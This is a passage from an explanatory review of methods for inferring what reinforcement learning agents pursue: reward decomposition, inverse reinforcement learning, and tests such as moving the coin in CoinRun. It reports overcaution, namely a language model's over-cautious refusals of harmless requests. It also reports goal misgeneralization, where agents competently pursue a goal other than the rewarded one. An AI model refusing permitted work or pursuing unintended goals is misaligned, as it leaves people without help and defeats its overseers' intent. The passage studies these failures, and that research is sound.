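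Juozapaitis and colleagues replaced the maximum with the value of the next action with the best total over all terms. They proved that the separate estimates then converge to the correct values for the best policy if the agent stores them in a table with an entry for each state and action. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, though a simple network version came very close to the true values in the grid world. Septon and colleagues trained their agents with HRA and checked that this did not harm the agents' driving, but good driving does not show that the separate estimates are correct.

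In the landing task, HRA also gave large positive values to terms that could only be penalties. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to small early errors that training had amplified. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, saw another landing agent's crash estimate fluctuate above and below zero. Forcing the estimate to stay negative made it easier to interpret and left performance unchanged, so agents that land equally well can yield different explanations.

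Even an accurate term comes out of a neural network that nobody has explained, so the estimate of −1.0 for collisions on the left might still depend on door frames rather than people. The label "collision" only identifies the reward that the engineers trained the estimate to predict. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that the gopher influenced an agent's decision in the Atari game Gopher, because the gopher term was 0.396 higher for moving left than for moving left while firing, and the ground term was 0.047 lower. The subtraction shows that the gopher term influenced the decision, but finding out whether the network was responding to the gopher on the screen would take an experiment, such as moving the gopher.

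*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* offers a partial check by pairing its reward bars with saliency maps, which mark the parts of the input that seem to matter for each estimate. But Septon and colleagues warn that such maps may not be faithful to the network either.

Reweighting has a different problem, which is that each estimate assumes the robot will follow its old policy after the next action. Suppose that going left slowly would score 5.3 for delivery, −0.4 for collisions and −2.0 for energy. The total of 2.9 is just below the 3.0 for going left at full speed, so the old policy goes at full speed. With the collision weight doubled, going left slowly scores 2.5, more than the 2.1 for going right. A retrained robot would therefore go left slowly, but the reweighted robot turns right because its estimate for the left corridor still assumes full speed. The reweighted terms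 correctly predict what this robot will do, but not what a robot trained with the doubled weight would do.

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, prove how far reweighting can be relied on. If the old estimates are exact, an agent that acts on the reweighted ones does at least as well under the new weights as it would by keeping its old policy. Its loss compared with the best policy for the new weights is at most

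2 / (1 − γ) × (largest feature size) × (distance between old and new weights)

plus an allowance for errors in the estimates. With a discount factor of 0.99, raising the collision weight from 50 to 100 gives a limit of at least 10,000 points, which is no help in a choice worth about two. This is a worst case, and reweighting can work well in practice. In a navigation task with frequently changing rewards, agents that reused a whole library of old policies in this way, and kept learning, earned more than twice the average return of the best rival method.

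MacGlashan and colleagues extended decomposition to actor-critic agents by splitting up the critic. They measure a term's influence by how much the critic's push on the action would change without it. A large term can have no influence if it is about the same for every action. For a simulated two-legged walker, the reward for moving forward had the most influence until the walker was about to fall into a pit, when the penalty for falling had the most. But these figures describe the critic, and removing the falling term from it after training would not change how the actor walks.

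### What people learn from reward bars

Septon and colleagues also tested whether reward bars help people understand agents. They trained four agents to drive on a simulated highway and three to play Pacman, with different reward weights. For example, one highway agent got 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right-most lane. After exclusions, the highway study had 127 participants and the Pacman study had 159. Each participant saw examples of an agent's behaviour, with or without reward bars, taken either from typical moments or from moments when the choice of action mattered a lot. They then judged which term in each pair of reward terms the agent prioritized.

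The bars improved people's answers in both studies (p < 0.02 for every highway comparison and p < 0.001 for Pacman). For the fast driver described above, participants who saw the bars were right 44 percent of the time with typical moments and 55 percent with important ones, compared with 18 and 26 percent for those who didn't. Overall, showing important moments instead of typical ones made a clear difference only in Pacman, among people who had no bars.

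Later work found that bars alone leave many people confused. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) added videos of what would have happened if the agent had taken its second-best action. In studies with 115 and 49 participants, people who saw only the bars were right 45 and 48 percent of the time, while those who also saw the videos were right 64 and 63 percent of the time. But just over half of the participants in the smaller study ranked the combination last of the three types of explanation. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) also notes that reward decomposition requires engineers to design the agent and its reward function for it from the start.

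These studies measured whether people could work out an agent's priorities, not whether the bars were faithful. Septon and colleagues concede that reward bars may have been "too suited" to their task, since the bars come close to displaying the answer. For Pacman, they determined the correct answers partly from the agents' own value estimates, which the bars also displayed. Participants could have scored just as well if shown accurate bars from a critic that a frozen actor never consulted. A test of faithfulness would need to change the agents, for instance by halving one reward term and checking whether their choices shifted as the bars implied.

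## Fitting a reward to behaviour and finding the others that fit

The building manager has only the robot's logs, so can't halve a reward term inside the robot and watch what changes. Inverse reinforcement learning can find a reward function that fits the logs and often predicts well, but other reward functions fit equally well, and some of them give a contrary explanation.

### From logs to weights

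The manager first chooses features, the things the reward may depend on. Suppose the manager picks the engineers' three features and, to keep the arithmetic short, takes the weights of 10 for delivery and 0.1 for energy as known, so that only the collision weight, w, is unknown. At the doorway, walking pace is still worth 7.4. Full speed is worth 7.6 − 0.02w, because it carries a 2 percent chance of a bump.

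The manager also needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how reward leads to action. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three most common ones. Under optimality, the agent always takes the action with the highest value. Under Boltzmann rationality it is noisily optimal, and makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones:

P(action) ∝ e^(β × value of the action)

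β measures how strongly the agent favours better actions over worse ones. Under maximal causal entropy, the agent maximizes reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied, which gives a formula of the same form.

Suppose the robot slowed down in 978 of 1,000 approaches. Optimality can't explain the other 22 unless the two speeds were exactly tied. Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, the odds of slowing are e^(0.02w − 0.2) to 1. With a weight w of 50, the robot would slow in 69 percent of approaches, and with a weight of 200, in 97.8 percent, so the manager settles on 200.

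Real logs cover many states, and a choice in one affects what is possible in the next. Rawat and Rust describe the standard routine. A program picks trial weights, computes how a noisily optimal agent with those weights would behave in every state, and calculates how probable the logged actions would be. It then adjusts the weights and repeats until that probability stops rising. Rawat and Rust also point out that the noise can be interpreted in different ways. Economists usually assume that the agent knows something the observer doesn't, so each choice was optimal at the time. In machine learning, the noise often represents a taste for variety. Both interpretations give the same formula for the choice probabilities.

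Finally, the manager checks the fitted weight against approaches left out of the fit. A quieter door makes a better test than the same doorway, where the plain rule "slow down 97.8 percent of the time" would predict the robot's behaviour just as well. If the chance of a bump at the quieter door is 0.5 percent, a weight of 200 predicts that the robot will slow in only 69 percent of approaches, while a door-frame rule still predicts about 98 percent. If the robot did slow in about 69 percent, that would support the predictive claim.

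### Two rewards for one corridor

Even perfect predictions of an agent's behaviour do not determine its reward function. For example, an agent might move between neighbouring cells in a row of three, A, B and C, with a discount factor of 0.9. Entering C earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and no other move earns anything. The best policy is to walk to C.

We can now disguise this reward with a technique called potential shaping. It assigns an arbitrary number Φ, the potential, to every state. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it collects the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays the potential of the state it leaves:

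new reward = old reward + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

With potentials of 0, 5 and 0 for A, B and C, the rewards become:

| Move | Old reward | New reward | Old value of the move | New value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B to C | 1 | 1 + 0 − 5 = −4 | 1 | −4 |
| B to A | 0 | 0 + 0 − 5 = −5 | 0.81 | −4.19 |

The agent gains nothing by repeatedly re-entering B for the 4.5, because a round trip from A earns 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. Walking from A to C earns 4.5 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.9, as before. At B, going on to C beats turning back by 0.19 under either reward. The best policy is therefore the same. A Boltzmann-rational agent would also make the same mistakes equally often, because its choices depend only on the differences between values.

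The old reward suggests that the agent enters C because it likes C, while the new one suggests that it likes reaching B and accepts a penalty of 4 in C only because turning back would bring a larger penalty. Davidson's point was that a person can have several reasons for one action, but these two explanations contradict each other, and no amount of data from this corridor will show which is right.

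Many rewards can fit the same behaviour because a reward has more free numbers than a policy. For an agent with 100 states and 4 actions, a policy has 300 free numbers, since the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. A reward for every action in every state has 400. The difference is one number per state, which is what a potential supplies. Rawat and Rust report that, without prior restrictions on the reward, observers can narrow it down only to a family whose members differ by potential-based terms, even when they know the discount factor and how the environment responds.

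One member of the family fits any behaviour. It sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. At the doorway, slowing down then gets a reward of −0.02 and full speed gets −3.8. These numbers only restate how often the robot took each action in the logs, so saying that it slowed because it prefers −0.02 to −3.8 explains nothing, even though the reward passes every test of fit.

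A reward can also depend on what happens after an action, which creates another ambiguity. Skalse and Abate note that we can move reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing any policy's expected return, as long as the average stays the same. For example, if 2 percent of full-speed approaches end in a collision, a penalty of 50 per collision has the same expected value as a penalty of 1 for every full-speed approach and none for collisions. The first reward suggests that the robot is trying to avoid hitting people, while the second suggests that it is trying to avoid going fast near doors. A manager who allows only collisions as a feature rules out the second explanation before looking at any data.

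### A maximizer, a minimizer and a rule

So far the observer has known the behavioural model. Without that knowledge the ambiguity gets worse. In the corridor, these three agents move identically:

- A maximizer gets 1 for entering C and picks the action with the highest value.
- A minimizer gets −1 for entering C and picks the action with the lowest value.
- A rule-follower has no reward and always steps to the right.

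Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann drew attention to this problem in 2018. They argued that simplicity can't settle the matter, although most people would choose the maximizer as the simplest account. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports their proof that degenerate solutions always exist for methods that learn the reward and the behavioural model together from a single stream of data and prefer jointly simple pairs. The corridor shows why this is plausible. The minimizer's description differs from the maximizer's by little more than a minus sign, and the rule-follower's is shorter than both because it leaves out the reward.

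Watching the agent in more places rules out some explanations, but others still fit. If we turn the corridor round so that C is on the left, the rule "step right" fails. A longer rule could still cover both corridors, and eventually we could treat the agent's entire program as a rule that contains some arithmetic. That description need not be much longer than one that calls part of the arithmetic a reward.

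Still, the argument has less force for trained networks than for people. The maximizer and the minimizer behave alike in every possible environment, so for a robot the choice between them is little more than a choice of sign. For a person it matters a great deal, because it affects what we should do for them. The choice between a maximizer and a rule does matter for a robot, and researchers can investigate it by searching inside the network for a state that encodes C. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument rules out inferring the answer from the shortest summary of the behaviour.

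### Ways to narrow the choice

We can distinguish the two corridor rewards by changing the environment. Suppose we add a hatch at B that ends the episode and earns nothing under either reward. The agent will walk past the hatch if it gets 1 for entering C, and leave through the hatch if it loses 4 for entering C.

Amin and Singh proposed making this systematic by letting the experimenter choose the environments. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two environments are enough to identify the reward up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in them. The theorem assumes that choices follow the maximal-causal-entropy model, that the observer knows the noise level and the agent's discount factor, and that the reward is the same in both environments. Later work that Rawat and Rust cite shows that an observer who doesn't know the discount factor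 can identify it along with the reward by observing agents that plan over different horizons.

Prior knowledge can determine the rewards just as a second environment can. If the observer knows the reward for one action in each state, such as standing still, there are as many equations as unknowns, and the other rewards can be calculated. Rawat and Rust warn that assuming this reward is far from harmless. If the assumption is wrong, the model will still fit the behaviour perfectly, but the inferred rewards will be wrong and predictions for new conditions may fail.

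Another reply is that the remaining ambiguity is often harmless. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by potential shaping, by moving reward between outcomes as in the collision example, or by multiplying everything by a positive number. If the observer has the right Boltzmann or maximal-causal-entropy model, every reward that fits perfectly will rank policies as the true one does, which is enough to choose the best policy for the same environment. Rawat and Rust note that some predictions about changed environments are also the same under every reward that fits.

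But rewards that rank every policy the same way can give different explanations, such as "It likes C" and "C carries a penalty of 4." An observer who knows the noise level can safely assert only what all the fitting rewards have in common, for instance that at B the agent's value for continuing is 0.19 higher than its value for turning back.

### Small errors in the assumptions

All these results depend on having the right behavioural model. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask how far the inferred reward can be from the true one if the model is slightly wrong. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders.

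| Error | What Skalse and Abate prove |
|---|---|
| A slightly wrong picture of the agent's policy | For Boltzmann rationality and maximal causal entropy, nothing guarantees a distance below 1 |
| Any error in the discount factor | For all three standard models, nothing guarantees a distance below 0.5 |
| Any error about the effects of actions | The same |
| Any error in the noise level | No harm under Boltzmann rationality or maximal causal entropy |

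In the corridor, a small error about discounting can lead an observer to infer the wrong reward. Suppose the agent's true reward has a potential of 25 at B instead of 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent walks to C as before. With a factor of 0.89, it would do better by going back and forth between A and B forever, which is worth −23.93 from B, while entering C is worth −24. An observer who sees the agent walk to C but wrongly believes that the factor is 0.89 will therefore reject the true reward, and will probably conclude that the agent simply gets 1 for entering C.

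The manager can just as easily be wrong about the effects of actions. If the manager thinks a full-speed approach has a 1 percent chance of a bump when it is really 2 percent, they will infer a collision weight of 400 instead of 200 from the same logs. The manager may also be wrong about which actions were available. If a speed limiter sometimes held the robot to walking pace near doors, the manager would attribute the limiter's effect to a dislike of collisions. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that errors of this kind can be catastrophic.

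Doubling β has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every reward weight, so if all the weights are fitted, an error in the noise level multiplies them by the same factor and leaves the trade-offs between them unchanged. The manager had fixed the delivery and energy weights in advance, so an error in β would change the collision weight relative to them. With β set to 4.7 instead of 1, the fitted collision weight would have been about 50, the engineers' own figure, instead of 200. Both figures therefore depend on the manager's assumptions as well as the logs.

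These theorems describe the worst case, and some of the worst cases are odd. Suppose two Boltzmann-rational agents have β = 1, and one gains 0.01 for entering C while the other loses 0.01. At B, they step into C 50.05 and 49.75 percent of the time. Their policies are almost the same even though their rewards are opposites, so a slight error in measuring the policy could lead an observer to confuse them. A robot that slows 978 times in 1,000 is clearly responding to something, and the theorems don't imply that a reward fitted to its logs would typically be badly wrong. Chan and colleagues, whom Skalse and Abate cite, found in experiments that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors but that the errors shrink as the models improve.

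An observer can also rule out the worst cases by considering only a few kinds of reward, as the manager did by fitting a single weight. Skalse and Abate point out that this works only if the true reward is among those considered. If the robot responds to door frames, no collision weight is correct, but the fit will still return one.

### Recovering a reward that somebody knows

The best check on an inferred reward is to compare it with the reward used in training. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *IR³* for language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In such training, a network called a reward model stands in for people's judgements by scoring each response. They trained Llama-2-7B with five different reward models, so they knew which reward had shaped each resulting model.

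Beigi and colleagues then tried to recover the reward from responses alone. For each prompt, they took one response from the trained model and four from the original, and trained a separate network to give the trained model's response the highest score. They used this score as the recovered reward. Its rank correlation with the true reward model was between 0.81 and 0.89, and the two agreed on which of a pair of responses was better 84 to 88 percent of the time. They also trained new models from the same starting point on the recovered rewards. GPT-4 preferred these models' responses to those of the models trained on the true rewards 45.8 to 49.2 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean that the two were indistinguishable.

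The true rewards were known, so this is good evidence that the method can support the training claim. The method gives weaker evidence about a model whose training is secret. The recovered reward, according to the equations in *IR³*, is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the trained model and its probability under the original, plus a constant for each prompt. We can calculate that quantity for almost any pair of models, even if the trained one only learned to imitate a set of examples. It is similar to the reward that restates the logged frequencies. Matching the behaviour also doesn't require a separate reward. DPO, a training method that learns directly from pairs of better and worse responses, came closer to the trained model than the recovered reward did, at 49.6 percent against 48.1.

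Beigi and colleagues say they aim to find the objective that a model has internalized. To make the recovered reward readable, they split it into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a small number of active parts. They found 19 features linked to over-cautious refusals, such as hedging and stock safety phrases. Further training that penalized these features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 percent. This shows that the changed reward affected the model trained on it. But they took the activations from the network that computes the recovered reward and did not look for the features inside the language model, so the study does not test the representation and operative claims.

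*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) recovers rewards as short, readable Python programs. A language model writes candidate programs meant to score the states in demonstrations above the states that a random agent reaches, then repeatedly revises them using the states they score wrongly. In BabyAI, a set of small maze tasks, eight demonstrations per task were enough to produce programs that separated the two kinds of state perfectly, including in examples held back from the search. New agents trained on such a program succeeded 92 percent of the time across many tasks, compared with 95 percent for agents trained on the true reward. GAIL, a rival method that represents the reward as a neural network, reached 31 percent with 2,000 demonstrations per task.

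Perfect separation did not always produce well-trained agents. In a task about opening matching doors, agents trained on the recovered program succeeded 35 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for those trained on the true reward. Sapora and colleagues note more generally that a correct reward can be poorly shaped, giving the agent too little guidance on the way to the goal.

The demonstrations in BabyAI came from a bot that solves the mazes with an algorithm. A program that rewards reaching the red ball correctly describes what the bot achieves, and if an agent is trained on that program, the program becomes a cause of the agent's behaviour. For the bot, however, GRACE supports only the predictive claim, because the code describes the task and the bot may work in a quite different way.

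### Fitting a reward that nobody knows

Without a true reward to compare with, researchers need some other check. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, borrow a model that psychologists developed for polite speech. A typical question describes somebody who thinks a friend's cake deserves one star out of five and asks which of eight phrases, such as "not amazing", that person would use. The model assumes that speakers are noisily optimal and maximize

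ω_inf × informativeness + ω_soc × kindness + ω_pre × presentation

where presentation is the value of appearing to strike a particular balance between honesty and kindness. Murthy and colleagues fitted the weights to the answers of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On held-out answers, the average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for weights drawn at random. That is a low bar, since even a simple table of how often each phrase occurs might clear it.

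Their experiments with changed conditions are more informative. When a model was prompted to be informative rather than kind, the fitted weight on informativeness rose. We should expect this if the weights reflect something real about the model's choices, although the prompt may have changed much else and nobody altered a weight inside the network. Murthy and colleagues also further trained two open models on different sets of human or artificial feedback. Feedback data focused on truthfulness and following instructions led to a higher weight on informativeness than data focused on harmlessness. This supports a version of the training claim, that the choice of feedback data helped cause the trade-off, though the choice of starting model seemed to matter more. Murthy and colleagues concede that the goals in the formula, which come from research on people, might not be the ones that best describe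 language models.

In *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), Chu, Wu and colleagues infer an "effective reward" for chatbots that people use as companions. They used a language model to categorize about 47,000 turns of conversation with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. It sorted users' messages into five categories, such as distress or a request for help, and the replies into seven, such as advice or a follow-up question. They then used a maximal-causal-entropy model to fit a reward for each combination of message and reply category.

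This gives 35 rewards to account for 30 free frequencies, so a close fit is to be expected. On held-out dialogues, the fitted model came within 0.02 nats per turn of a table of smoothed reply frequencies, a difference of about 2 percent in the probability of a typical reply. It did better than the table in rare situations where safety was at stake. A model that also used the chatbot's previous reply beat every model that used only the user's current message, which suggests that the chatbots were responding to something the reward left out.

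The audit's main finding is that GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions as the weeks went by. For users in emotional distress with no outside trigger, the probability of a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week over four weeks. This finding is useful to anyone monitoring the chatbot, and it doesn't depend on describing the behaviour in terms of reward. Chu and colleagues say that their estimates support claims about "how systems respond, not why". This is the predictive claim, and it is limited to conversations like those in the sample.

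Howard, Hawes and Kunze (2025), in *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles*, are more ambitious. They try to explain one car's behaviour by another's, for example that a green car slowed because a red one overtook it and the green car's driver puts safety first. For a single decision by the green car's driver, their program simulates the actions the driver could have taken. It scores each simulated outcome by how closely it resembles what really happened, then finds the weights on features such as following distance, speed and lane changes that best reproduce the scores. The driver's actual choice therefore counts as the best by construction. And because the program fits new weights for each decision, the weights from one decision make no prediction that the next could refute.

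To check whether the overtaking caused the slowing, the program uses the fitted weights to plan for the green car twice, once with the red car overtaking and once with it staying in its lane. If the two plans differ enough, the program reports a cause. Howard and colleagues tested the program on 115 scenes from recordings of German motorways, checking whether it linked two cars driving close together and left out unrelated cars. This test is relevant to the part of the explanation about the red car, but it does not check what the green car's driver wanted. Both plans come from Howard and colleagues' planner, and the real driver never faced the same stretch of road without the red car.

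## Changing the situation to separate rival goals

Trained agents are easier to study than the green car's driver, whom nobody can put back on the same stretch of motorway without the red car. Researchers can place an agent in almost any situation they can build or simulate, so they can look for one in which explanations that fit the logs equally well predict different behaviour.

### Designing the test

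The building manager could begin by listing the objectives that fit the robot's logs. The robot may slow down to avoid collisions, or because it sees a door frame, or because it has learned at which places in the building slowing paid off. The manager then works out what the robot would do under each explanation in some new situations:

| Situation | Avoids collisions | Responds to door frames | Responds to known places |
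|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar doorway | Slow | Slow | Slow |
| People crossing an open warehouse | Slow | Full speed | Full speed |
| Familiar doorway sealed with glass | Full speed | Slow | Slow |
| New doorway in a familiar corridor | Slow | Slow | Full speed |

The warehouse and the new doorway together are enough to tell the three explanations apart.

The engineers must freeze the network's weights during the test. If training continued, the robot might learn to slow down for people in the warehouse, and its behaviour would no longer show what it had learned in the office. The manager should also write down the predictions before the test, because one can nearly always find some reward that fits a result afterwards.

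### Moving the coin

The best-known test of this kind uses CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. A character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. In these levels, an agent trying to get the coin would take the same actions as one trying to run to the right.

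Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an actor-critic agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps, with a reward of 10 for the coin. They then moved the coin to a random reachable place and ran the agent without further training. It generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level, still handling the obstacles competently. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to pursue a goal other than the rewarded one. The key-collecting agent described earlier comes from the same study, as does a maze agent whose internals the next section examines.

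The coin reward did shape the CoinRun agent's policy, so the training claim is true of this agent. But the predictive claim is false, because anyone who explained the agent's running by the coin's value would have expected it to stop for the coin in the new levels.

An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so the results need a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of them, while a program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right got it in 55.50 percent. The agent's score is therefore weak evidence that it was even partly aiming for coins. Armstrong and colleagues thought its small advantage probably came from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level the agent kept jumping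 against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit a coin it couldn't see. Their agent hit the coin somewhat more often than that, so the coin may have slightly influenced its behaviour.

The agent might have been heading for the end wall rather than running to the right, because the coin had always been next to that wall. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

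The critic's value estimates, by contrast, were highest when the agent was just left of the wall, and across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Explaining the agent's choices by these estimates is risky because the actor doesn't use them to choose actions. Someone who explained the choices this way would have said that the agent's goal was to reach the wall, and would have been wrong about what it did next.

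The permeable wall doesn't show whether the agent represents "as far right as possible" as a goal or has a strong tendency to press right, combined with good reflexes for obstacles. In the second case, it would be much like the rule-follower that always stepped right in the corridor with cells A, B and C.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent was much more likely to go for it in the test, and more variety helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result from a replication, in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level learned to get coins anywhere in the level. So before citing a training reward as an agent's goal, it helps to check how often training separated the reward from its usual signs. The delivery robot's training never separated them, because people in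 its training building only ever stepped out of doorways.

Armstrong and colleagues also tried to automate listing rival objectives. Their proprietary method, ACE, compared the training levels with images from 50 test levels in which the agent got no reward information. It produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could choose between them by looking at one picture of each. After 100,000 more steps of training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels. An agent trained to maximize the average of both candidates, with no help from a person, got it in 65.42 percent. Both agents had kept learning in the test levels, so these figures don't show which goal the original agent pursued. The results do show that software can sometimes find the relevant rival objective.

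### Making the outcome worthless

Another approach is to leave the situation alone and change what the outcome is worth, as in the earlier devaluation test with mice. The classic experiment on outcome devaluation dates from 1981. Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, and also gave them another food that did not depend on pressing. The procedure has three stages:

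1. The rat learns that pressing the lever brings pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the rat eats pellets and then gets an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill. It comes to dislike the pellets.
3. The rat gets access to the lever again, but pressing now delivers nothing.

If the rat presses because it expects a pellet and wants one, it should now press less. If the sight of the lever triggers pressing by habit, the rat should keep pressing, because nothing has weakened the link between the lever and the response. The lever delivers nothing in the last stage because even a habit would fade if pressing led to something unpleasant. Illness alone might also make a rat press less, so experimenters can use a second food and compare rats that have come to dislike the food they worked for with rats that have come to dislike the other one.

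The results depend on how much training the animals have had. Moderately trained animals tend to press less for a devalued food. *Navigation through the complex world* (Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues, 2023) notes that extensively trained animals often keep pressing, but that animals remain sensitive to devaluation if experimenters disrupt the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits. This supports the psychologists' interpretation, because the behaviour and the brain intervention point to the same division.

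Even so, an animal that stops pressing may not have planned ahead. Carvalho and colleagues point out that it could instead combine a stored prediction of which states follow from each action, called a successor representation, with the current value of those states. They describe an experiment by Momennejad and colleagues that can distinguish this from planning. People learned that starting point A led through C to 10 dollars and that B led through D to 1 dollar. They then relearned only the second half of each route, which had changed so that B was now the better start. For some people, the two rewards had swapped places. For others, the rewards stayed in place, but C now led to the 1 dollar and D to the 10.

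| Learner | After the rewards are swapped | After the routes are swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Stored value for each starting point | A | A |
| Stored prediction of where each start leads | B | A |
| Planning with a model | B | B |

People adjusted to both changes but did better when the rewards were swapped, which suggests that they used a mixture of planning and stored predictions. Passing a devaluation test would be evidence that an artificial agent stores the outcome's value separately and that this value affects its choice. To show that the agent plans, researchers would also have to change where its actions lead.

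The test is informative only if the trained network can learn that the outcome has lost its value without practising the action. It could do this, for example, through an input that describes what is currently wanted or a learned reward estimate that researchers can retrain separately. The network must also be able to recognize the outcome and have had a chance to learn which action produces it. The CoinRun agent, like the frozen delivery robot, fails the first condition because its input contains no information that coins are now worthless. Retraining the whole network on worthless coins wouldn't help, since this could change how the agent runs as well as what it values.

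*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes a machine version but does not run it. Researchers would train two identical copies of an agent to earn rewards, one briefly and one at length. They would then set the reward for an outcome to zero in a separate phase, or tell the agent that the outcome is worthless, and test both copies without feedback. If only the copy with long training kept responding, that would resemble habit in animals. But Schulz and Scheuber warn that agents can solve a simple task in many ways, so behaviour alone would establish little. Researchers would also check whether the agent still represents which response earns which outcome. If they could identify a pathway from cue to response in the network, they would silence it to see whether the agent becomes sensitive to the outcome's value again.

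Language models raise a further problem because their training text discusses habits, and a model might behave as that text would lead one to expect. Schulz and Scheuber suggest asking models from other developers to predict the result beforehand, and giving less weight to results that those models predict correctly. A related method, described later, changes what a language model believes about its grader.

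### Scoring how well a goal predicts choices

Each test so far has compared a few predictions with what the agent did. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for the same purpose, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better we can predict an agent's choices by assuming it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

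The assumption has to allow for clumsy agents as well as perfect ones. For each level of success that an agent could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the policy that reaches that level while otherwise being as random as possible. In the standard mathematical set-up for reinforcement learning, these policies follow the Boltzmann formula from the previous section, with β setting how strongly the agent favours better actions. If p_β is the probability that such a policy gives to an action, the score of a policy π for a utility function U is

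MEG(π, U) = max over β of E_π [ Σ ( log p_β(action taken) − log(1 / number of available actions) ) ]

The sum runs over all the agent's decisions, and E_π is the average over what happens when the agent follows π. Suppose an agent has four actions to choose from and the best-fitting model gives a probability of 0.7 to each action it takes. Each decision then contributes

log 0.7 − log 0.25 = −0.36 + 1.39 = 1.03 nats

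where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The most that one decision can contribute is log 4, or 1.39 nats, when the model predicts the action with certainty. Ten such decisions would score 10.3 out of a possible 13.9. An agent that took its best action only 70 percent of the time, and each of three equally bad ones 10 percent of the time, would score much less, about 0.45 nats per decision, because the model would give a probability of only 0.1 to its mistakes.

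Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, because β adjusts to compensate. A policy that always takes the worst action scores as high as one that always takes the best, so the maximizer and the minimizer from the previous section would get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give minimizers a negative score instead.

In a small grid world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area from one square to four and scored how goal-directed the best policy was for each size. The score for the true reward fell as the task got easier, since doing well was less likely to be deliberate. The score stayed high when they instead used whichever utility function best predicted the policy, because the best policy always heads for the nearest goal squares and so looks strongly directed at those squares alone. An observer relying on this second score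 would have attributed to the agent a narrower goal than the reward it was optimal for.

The score also depends on where the researchers measure it. In the original CoinRun levels, a utility function for coins and one for the right-hand end would score the same, so researchers still have to move the coin to separate the two goals. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice takes them to different places. The score also depends on the variables used to define utility. With a flexible enough set of utility functions, any agent that always acts the same way in the same state gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking exactly the actions it takes. This goal only restates the agent's behaviour, just as the earlier reward restates the logged frequencies. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by defining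 utility over outcomes instead of actions.

Finally, random guessing is a weak baseline. An agent that always moves right would also score well on a test for the goal of reaching the right-hand end. A high score therefore supports the claim that the goal predicts the agent's behaviour, but it does not distinguish having that goal from following a rule that produces the same movements.

### Failing for another reason

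If the robot drives at people in the warehouse, it may lack the goal of avoiding them, or it may have that goal but fail to see them under the warehouse lights or not have learned how to brake on a smooth floor. A robot that slows at the glass barrier may be trying to avoid people without understanding that they can't pass through glass.

Langosco and colleagues tried to calculate whether an agent fails because it lacks ability or because it has a different goal. They compared how well two groups of models predicted an agent's path through a grid. The first group were agents that head for some goal square, and the second were "devices", which choose each move by a fixed rule based on what is in front of them. The researchers constructed the test paths themselves. When a path led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that it came from a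 goal-directed agent. When a path imitated a policy that had memorized one route and moved at random elsewhere, the probability was only 0.07. They say that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

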